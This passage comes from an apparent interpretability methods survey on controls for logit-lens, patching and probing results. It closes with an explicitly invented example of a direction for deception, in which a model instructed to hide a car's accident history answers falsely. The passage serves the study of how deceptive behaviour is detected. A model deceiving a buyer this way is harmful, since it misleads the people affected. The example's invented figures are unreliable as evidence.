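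One of these neurons pushes the model's predictions towards the unigram distribution by raising rare tokens and lowering common ones. This works because the model overpredicts common tokens on average, even relative to their real frequency, and the neuron corrects for this. A reader who saw only the list of tokens it raises and lowers would expect it to push the predictions away from the unigram distribution.

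A frequency neuron can also appear in a circuit where it does nothing specific to the task. Suppose it adds α times the log of a token's frequency to that token's score. Its credit for preferring x to y is then

α × log(frequency of x / frequency of y)

If the correct answer is 20 times as common as the wrong one, the credit is about 3α, whatever the prompt is about. The credit is zero if the two tokens are equally common. It averages to zero across prompts if each token is the correct answer equally often and the neuron is equally active in both cases.

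### Naming heads and neurons by their tokens

Researchers often name a component by the top tokens that the logit lens gives for its output. For attention heads, these tokens depend heavily on how the lens is applied. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, compared the top 50 tokens for each head in GPT-2 medium with those for its whole layer. They found no relation until they multiplied the head's result by its output matrix, which converts it into residual stream coordinates. Even then, only the few heads with the largest output norms shared many top tokens with the layer.

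They also applied this to the Mary and John prompt in GPT-2 small. A negative head in layer 10 put "Mary" at the very bottom of the vocabulary, so the informative tokens were where few readers would look. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* labels heads by how much of each token's centred row lies within the directions the head can write. This measure is a length, so it has no sign, and a head that copies names could get the same label as one that suppresses them.

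*Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) is the most thorough check for neurons. Each neuron has a reader, the direction it responds to, and a writer, the direction it adds to the residual stream. Oh, Ahn and Yu trained models with 29 to 405 million parameters and examined the two directions together. In the largest model, the writer pointed at least partly against the reader in 83% of neurons, compared with half in a newly initialised model.

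To find which tokens a neuron promotes, Oh and colleagues projected its writer (output weight vector) through the unembedding matrix, then repeated the projection after deleting the matrix's one, four or eight leading directions from the writer. They tested the most strongly coupled neurons in each layer, nearly all of which were opposed. With the plain projection, the tokens these neurons promoted had a median frequency rank of about 9,200, against 11,300 for random neurons. Deleting the leading directions narrowed the gap, so some of the apparent bias toward common tokens came from a few directions that the matrix amplifies strongly. Deleting the first direction removed at most about 0.1% of a typical writer's length, so a token list can depend on a very small part of the vector it is supposed to describe.

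Oh and colleagues also measured how often a neuron's direct effect on the token scores is large enough to matter. They set the threshold at 0.25 of the gap between the model's two leading tokens, measured where the neuron is most active. Excluding neurons devoted to numbers, dates and similar material, about one in twelve passed, and five in six of those were in the last quarter of the layers. The share depends heavily on the threshold. Among all neurons, 10.6% passed, but 16.8% would pass at a threshold of 0.2 and 7.0% at 0.3.

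About 70% of the neurons had little direct effect on the scores and passed their output to neurons in later layers. These neurons may still matter to the prediction, but a list of the tokens they directly promote can't explain why, because their direct effect is too small.

Direct attribution agrees with full removal less well than the size of the effects suggests. In smaller eight-layer models, Oh and colleagues estimated the direct contribution of each layer's most strongly coupled neurons to the correct token, then removed those neurons and let later layers respond. The two results had opposite signs in 8 of 24 cases. In the 405-million-parameter model, later layers cancelled more than nine tenths of what such neurons wrote towards the output. About three quarters survived for the neurons with the strongest direct effect, so token lists are much more reliable for those neurons.

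In another test, the researchers reversed the writers of the 16 most opposed neurons in every layer. Strongly coupled neurons promote more common tokens than they suppress, so the plain projection suggests that the reversal should favour rarer words. Instead, the model's predictions moved towards common words, and by more than when the researchers reversed other neurons of similar size and activity. One possible reason is that these reversals also damaged the model's predictions more, and a damaged model may predict frequent words more often.

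### What patching can get wrong

Unlike a lens, a patching experiment measures the model's real output, and the unembedding matrix is part of the computation that produces it. If changing a head makes "John" more likely than "Mary", the head affects the model's behaviour, and this conclusion holds however the vocabulary is arranged.

*Distilled Circuits* reports that GPT-2's logit difference between the right and wrong numbers averaged 6.12 on a number-sequence task, which makes the right number about 450 times as likely as the wrong one. Disabling the circuit alone reduced the difference to −0.28, so the model no longer preferred the right number. Disabling everything except the circuit reduced the difference by only 19%. Choosing a different wrong number might change which components pass the threshold for inclusion, but the effect measured on the original pair would remain.

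The size of an effect is less reliable. The logit difference can change greatly between two tokens that the model was unlikely to produce. When Pythia-160M gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one, the two averaged 2.4% and 1.2%, so over 96% went to other tokens. Which components a circuit includes can also depend on the method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that different combinations of patching method and measure find different subsets of the heads in the Mary and John task, and that none finds them all.

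The evidence for labels that say what an activation represents is even weaker. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the activation at the second "John" with one from a prompt that had a different name there, which raised the early model's logit difference by 0.95. Replacing it with a random vector of the same norm raised the difference by 0.92. Both experiments show that the original activation was pushing the model towards the wrong name, but not what it represented. Someone who had run only the first experiment might have concluded that the new name caused the increase.

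Patching can also create an effect that the original computation didn't have. An activation from another prompt may bring in a competing name, and the improvement then comes from adding that name rather than removing the old one. Dahiya and Blondin avoided this by using averages over many names when they tested the copying heads. This problem comes from the choice of replacement, though, and would arise with any vocabulary.

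To justify the label "copying", they changed only what those heads read at the first "John", substituting the other name. In all four models, the heads then supported the original name less and the substitute more.

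## Controls and what each one rules out

Dahiya and Blondin could defend the label "copying" because they had one rival explanation in mind and ran an experiment that would have shown if it were true. A control rules out only the explanations it targets, so a direction can outperform every random direction and still only detect particular words.

### A random label for every word

A probe with enough capacity can memorise which label goes with which word, in which case its accuracy doesn't show that the activations represent the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this memorisation. They worked with ELMo, a network from before the transformer era, and with probes that assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

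1. Train a probe on the real tags.
2. Give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps in every sentence. "Cat" might always count as a preposition.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the random tags.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
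| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The control gives each word a random tag, so a probe can learn the tags only by memorizing them word by word. The largest probe scored 92.8% on these random tags, so it could have got most of its score on the real tags by memorizing them too, though this result doesn't show that it did.

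A probe can have high selectivity for a property that the layers inherited from the word embeddings rather than computed. If the embeddings of nouns already lie close together, a linear probe can find the nouns easily, while random tags are hard to learn because they cut across such groups. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe on a version of ELMo with trained word embeddings and untrained layers still reached 96.3% accuracy on the real tags, with a selectivity of 20.6.

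Comparing layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on the identity of the word, which is easier to decode from that layer.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the random control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it only one tag, so the best strategy is a lookup table. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing words is part of knowing a language. Instead, they measure how much more an activation reveals than the word alone. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part-of-speech tag was 3.61 bits. A context-free word vector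 reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT's vector to 0.23, so context added 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT's vector was more informative than the context-free one in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it was more informative in all eleven, by at most 12%.

Some of the estimated gains were negative, which is impossible for the true gain because BERT's vector also identifies the word. These small differences are therefore partly errors in training the probes. The comparison is still a more useful control for vocabulary than selectivity, because it measures how well a probe would do from the word alone. Using the model's own embeddings as the baseline would make the comparison a direct test for inheritance.

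The prompting method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can explain success on the control task. An activation that identifies the word already contains everything needed to look up its random tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids subtracting control-task accuracy. It instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, so memorising the labels takes more bits.

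Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a standard check in 2026. This check works best when the random labels are tied to the suspected confound, which may be something other than the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which vectors from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 probes outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

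### Random layers under trained embeddings

Randomising the layers while keeping the trained embeddings, as Heap and colleagues did, tests whether a finding is inherited rather than learned by the layers. If the finding survives, it doesn't require anything the layers learned. Trained networks can also do better than random ones in this kind of comparison. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

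Random layers might destroy information that trained layers would have passed on, so a finding could vanish even though the trained model inherits it from its embeddings. Researchers can check for this by testing whether a probe can still identify the current word in the randomised network. If the finding survives, the embeddings are sufficient to produce it, but the trained network may still compute the same pattern again from context. Because a randomised network predicts text very badly, this control can't show whether a model uses the pattern.

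### Random directions

When researchers add or remove a direction and the output changes, any disturbance of that size might have done the same. The usual control is a random direction of equal length, but this can be too weak. Suppose activations have 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates, ten with a variance of 100 and the rest with a variance of 1. Along a direction drawn uniformly at random, activations have a variance of about 2. Along a direction drawn from a normal distribution with the activations' own covariance, they have a variance of about 50. A direction derived from real activations probably resembles the second kind, so that kind is the better control. Korznikov and colleagues used both kinds of random direction as starting directions for their SAEs, and estimated the covariance from 100,000 tokens.

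*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) studies steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It compares each learned direction with three controls: random directions of the same length, directions from the same examples with shuffled labels, and directions that disrupt predictions on unrelated prompts just as much. The learned directions moved behaviour the intended way by 0.124 on average, while all three controls stayed near zero. Each comparison used only 20 directions, so another random direction would score higher than all 20 about 5% of the time.

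The baseline from a random replacement can be well above zero. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which tests models on questions about cause and effect, replacing a late activation with a random one corrected 31% of the yes/no answers the model had got wrong. Random activations make the model favour "Yes", which is sometimes correct. The real activation corrected more than half of the answers, but only the excess over 31% is evidence about its content.

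Comparing a direction with random directions does little to rule out a vocabulary confound. The direction for the word "lie" raises the score of "lie" far more than random directions do, so it would pass this control.

### Matched targets and a unigram baseline

If a lens ranks "lie" highly, we need to check whether it would rank similar tokens just as highly. Researchers can choose comparison words with the same frequency, unembedding row length (after centring) and number of tokens, and count how often the target ranks above them. The number of tokens matters because the first fragment of a split word gets probability from every word that begins with that fragment.

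*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reads a model's verdict on whether a statement is true from its scores for "True" and "False", using only spellings that are single tokens. It averages the scores for each word's spellings, because a sum could favor "True" just for having more of them.

Studies of similarity sometimes need to control for shared outputs too. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) tests whether networks group inputs by meaning. In its artificial languages, inputs with the same output label also share all their semantic properties, so grouping by output label would look like grouping by meaning. The paper repeats its analysis using only pairs of inputs with different labels and finds the same rise and later fall in semantic structure.

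A comparison with matched words can fail if the words aren't matched on the property that matters. It also can't distinguish a concept from the word for it. For example, "lie" can score higher than every matched word whether the activation represents lying or just the word.

A unigram baseline deals with a lens that falls back on common tokens:

corrected score of t = log(probability the lens gives t) − log(baseline probability of t)

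In the three-token example from the tuned lens section, the average probabilities were 40% for "the", 30% for "milk" and 30% for "Paris". A lens that returns these numbers for every text gets a corrected score of 0 for every token, which shows that it is uninformative. If a lens instead returns 45%, 40% and 15% for a text, "the" still ranks first by raw probability. The corrected scores are 0.12, 0.29 and −0.69, so "milk" ranks first after the correction.

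The best baseline is usually the lens's average output at the same layer over similar texts. Word counts from another corpus could leave some of the bias, because a lens's top tokens depend on the text used to fit it, as with the English and Chinese lenses of He and colleagues.

The correction favours very rare tokens. A token whose probability rises from one in ten million to one in a million scores 2.3, higher than "milk", so researchers need to set a minimum probability. The correction also lowers the scores of common words when they are correct. It doesn't remove the effect of common word pairs. After "of", "the" is more likely than usual and keeps a positive score, even if the vector contains only information about the current token. Testing the early guesses in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* would require a baseline averaged separately for each current token.

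### New words, missing cues and misleading cues

A probe tested on the words it saw in training may recognise the words instead of the property. Splitting the data by word rather than by sentence avoids this. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) uses such a split to estimate how much of a pattern at a word carries over from the preceding context. It fits the carry-over map only on words outside the set it analyses. In its OPT-BabyLM models, context explained up to 44% of the pattern at a quarter of the model's depth, but in Pythia it explained little at any depth.

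When the test words are new, a control task adds nothing, because a probe cannot predict the random label of a word it hasn't seen. But new words can still be too close to old ones, so all forms of a word, such as "Dog" and "dog" in the study of hierarchies, belong on the same side of the split. Even then, a probe trained on "lie" may classify "fib" correctly because the two words have similar embeddings, which is another case of inheritance.

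Cue tests separate meaning from wording in whole texts. They use one set of texts that keeps the meaning without the typical words and another that keeps the words without the meaning. Ma et al. and Wang et al. used these tests on reasoning features. Their weakness is that rewriting the texts can change the meaning or add new cues.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses deception pairs that differ only in the system prompt's persona, so the text that the probe scores is identical. A probe that only detected words in that text would therefore give both versions the same score. But if the persona description mentions lying, attention can carry that word forward into the activations of the answer.

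### Answers in arbitrary symbols

When a model is about to write "positive", an activation that represents its judgement can look the same as one that only prepares the word "positive". Relabelling the answers distinguishes the two.

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) separated an option's letter from its position in multiple-choice science questions, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Normally option A comes first, so a probe for the winning option could be detecting either its letter or its position. They trained probes on ordinary prompts, then reassigned the letters at random without moving the options. Just after the last option, probes in the middle layers still identified the winner's position but no longer its letter. Just before the answer, probes in late layers identified only the letter. The early signal is therefore not a prediction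 of the output token.

It is less clear that the model uses the early signal. Copying the values along the probe's directions from another run had a negligible effect at that position and a strong effect only at the final token before the answer. The probes also tracked an option's place in a list rather than its content.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) applies the same idea to patterns such as ABA and ABB. The correct token under one rule is wrong under the other, so training a probe on one rule and testing it on the other shows whether the probe tracks a token's role or its correctness.

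Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used relabelling to measure how much of an answer comes from the meaning of the label. They gave three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters twelve labelled sentences and asked for the label of another. In one of the four tasks, the sentences were about either animals or food. Each prompt came in four versions that differed only in the labels:

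- arbitrary symbols, "foo" and "bar"
- rare words, "zorp" and "quil"
- the concept's own words, "animal" and "food"
- the same words exchanged, so that sentences about animals had the label "food"

They scored each answer by its margin, the log-probability of the label that fits the examples minus that of the other label. With the natural words, the examples and the word meanings favour the same answer. With the exchanged words, they conflict. If R is the part of the margin that follows the examples and P the part that follows the meaning, then

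natural margin = R + P
exchanged margin = R − P

so R is half the sum of the two margins and P is half the difference. They repeated this in four sizes of Qwen3.

| Model | Natural margin | Exchanged margin | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

A researcher who used only natural labels would attribute the 4B model's whole margin of 5.40 to the examples, but nearly half of it comes from what the words mean. The two effects aren't fully separate, though. With "foo" and "bar" the same model's margin was only 1.62, well below R, so familiar labels also seem to strengthen the effect of the examples.

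The choice of labels also partly determined which heads counted as the circuit, even though the sentences and the task stayed the same. Gao and Gao had found 79 attention heads that carried most of the task with arbitrary labels. They switched to natural labels, kept only these heads at the last position, and replaced the output of all the others with values from other prompts with the same labels. In Qwen3-4B, only about a quarter of R survived. Keeping 110 more heads brought R to within 0.16 of normal when each replacement came from a single other prompt, and to 0.97 above normal when the replacements were averages. The added heads attended to the same places on symbol prompts but barely mattered there. Gao and Gao's explanation is that many more heads can promote a word like "animal" than an arbitrary token.

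Gao and Gao also found heads that reduce the influence of word meaning. As models get larger, the total effect of these heads grows in step with the exchanged margin, and Gao and Gao conclude that reducing this influence helps larger models follow exchanged labels. Results from four models are weak evidence for this conclusion, because the total effect of the heads that carry the examples also grew with each increase in size.

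The choice of baseline can distort the results. When head outputs were replaced with averages from ordinary text, the 67 identified heads did no better than a random set of the same size, or than no heads at all. An early version of the control averaged over prompts with different label pairs, which changed the odds by a factor of up to 2.7 in either direction. Only replacements from prompts with the same labels gave a fair test.

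Relabelling can fail because the new labels themselves affect the model's answers. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) found that when the examples carried assorted nonsense labels, models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those labels and less than 0.2% on "dog". A model that answers "foo" may only be repeating the kind of label it has seen, so researchers have to swap the labels and check that the answer changes accordingly. Familiar labels can affect answers too. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, models were almost always right when they answered A or B, but confidently wrong on the same items when they answered Yes or No.

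In an earlier experiment, *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) relabelled the answers as symbols and decoded tokens from the hidden vectors. The original label words became dominant at layer 24, then the symbols appeared and competed with them. The original words can't be the upcoming output, but they could still be the nearest tokens to a concept that isn't tied to any word.

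### Rivals and remaining gaps

| Control | Rival explanation | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random label for each word | The probe memorised the words | The property may come from the embeddings |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The pattern is inherited | The model may not use what its layers compute |
| Random directions, matched for length and covariance | Any change of that size has the effect | The direction may act through one word's row |
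| Targets matched for frequency, row length and token count | Any similar token would score as highly | The activation may represent only the word |
| Unigram baseline | The lens falls back on common tokens | The current token may explain the reading |
| Held-out words | The probe recognises its training words | New words may have similar embeddings |
| Texts without cues, cues without meaning | The detector responds to wording | Rewriting may add cues, and the model may not use the signal |
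| Answers in arbitrary symbols | The activation only prepares the output token | The symbols may have effects of their own |

### An invented deception direction

This example and its numbers are invented. Researchers subtract a model's average activation on honest answers from its average on deceptive ones. The logit lens gives "lie" and "false" as the top tokens of the resulting direction, and the direction separates deceptive from honest answers 90% of the time.

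In another test, the model has information that a used car has been in an accident and instructions to hide this from a buyer. When asked whether "The car has been in an accident" is true or false, it answers "false" 80% of the time. The researchers run four controls, and the table shows two ways they could turn out.

| Control | Word detector | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Random layers, trained embeddings: accuracy of a direction found the same way | 84% | 53% |
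| Cue test: honest texts with "lie" or "false" that the direction flags | 85% | 8% |
| Cue test: deceptive texts without those words that it flags | 10% | 81% |
| Deceptive answers after removing the direction (78% after removing matched random ones) | 40% | 40% |
| The same removal, with the answers relabelled K and M | 79% | 43% |

Removing the direction halves the deceptive answers in both columns, while removing random directions has almost no effect. This control alone can't show that the model uses a representation of deception, because "false" is the deceptive answer, and removing a direction that points towards its unembedding row directly lowers its score. Having the model answer K or M, with the two letters swapped in half the prompts, rules out this direct influence on the score, and the effect then disappears in the word-detector column. A unigram correction wouldn't have helped,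 because neither "lie" nor "false" is common enough for a lens to produce by default.

The argument that the direction reflects the model's computation depends on both the cue test and the relabelled removal. If the direction passed the cue test but removing it didn't change the K and M answers, it would detect deception in a text, but there would be no evidence that the model uses it to deceive. If it failed the cue test but removing it still changed those answers, the model would be using the direction, but "deception" would be the wrong name for it. The 53% result from the random network adds some support, provided that a probe can still identify words in that network.

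Even the results in the right-hand column would also fit a direction for "I have instructions to hide something" or for "deny the statement". To rule these out, the researchers would need prompts where the model deceives without instructions, and prompts where the honest answer is "false". Removing the direction should not change those honest answers. They could also compare the layers where removing the direction works with the layers where changing the answer works, as Gurnee and colleagues did for two-hop questions. This would help show whether the direction acts before the model has computed its answer.
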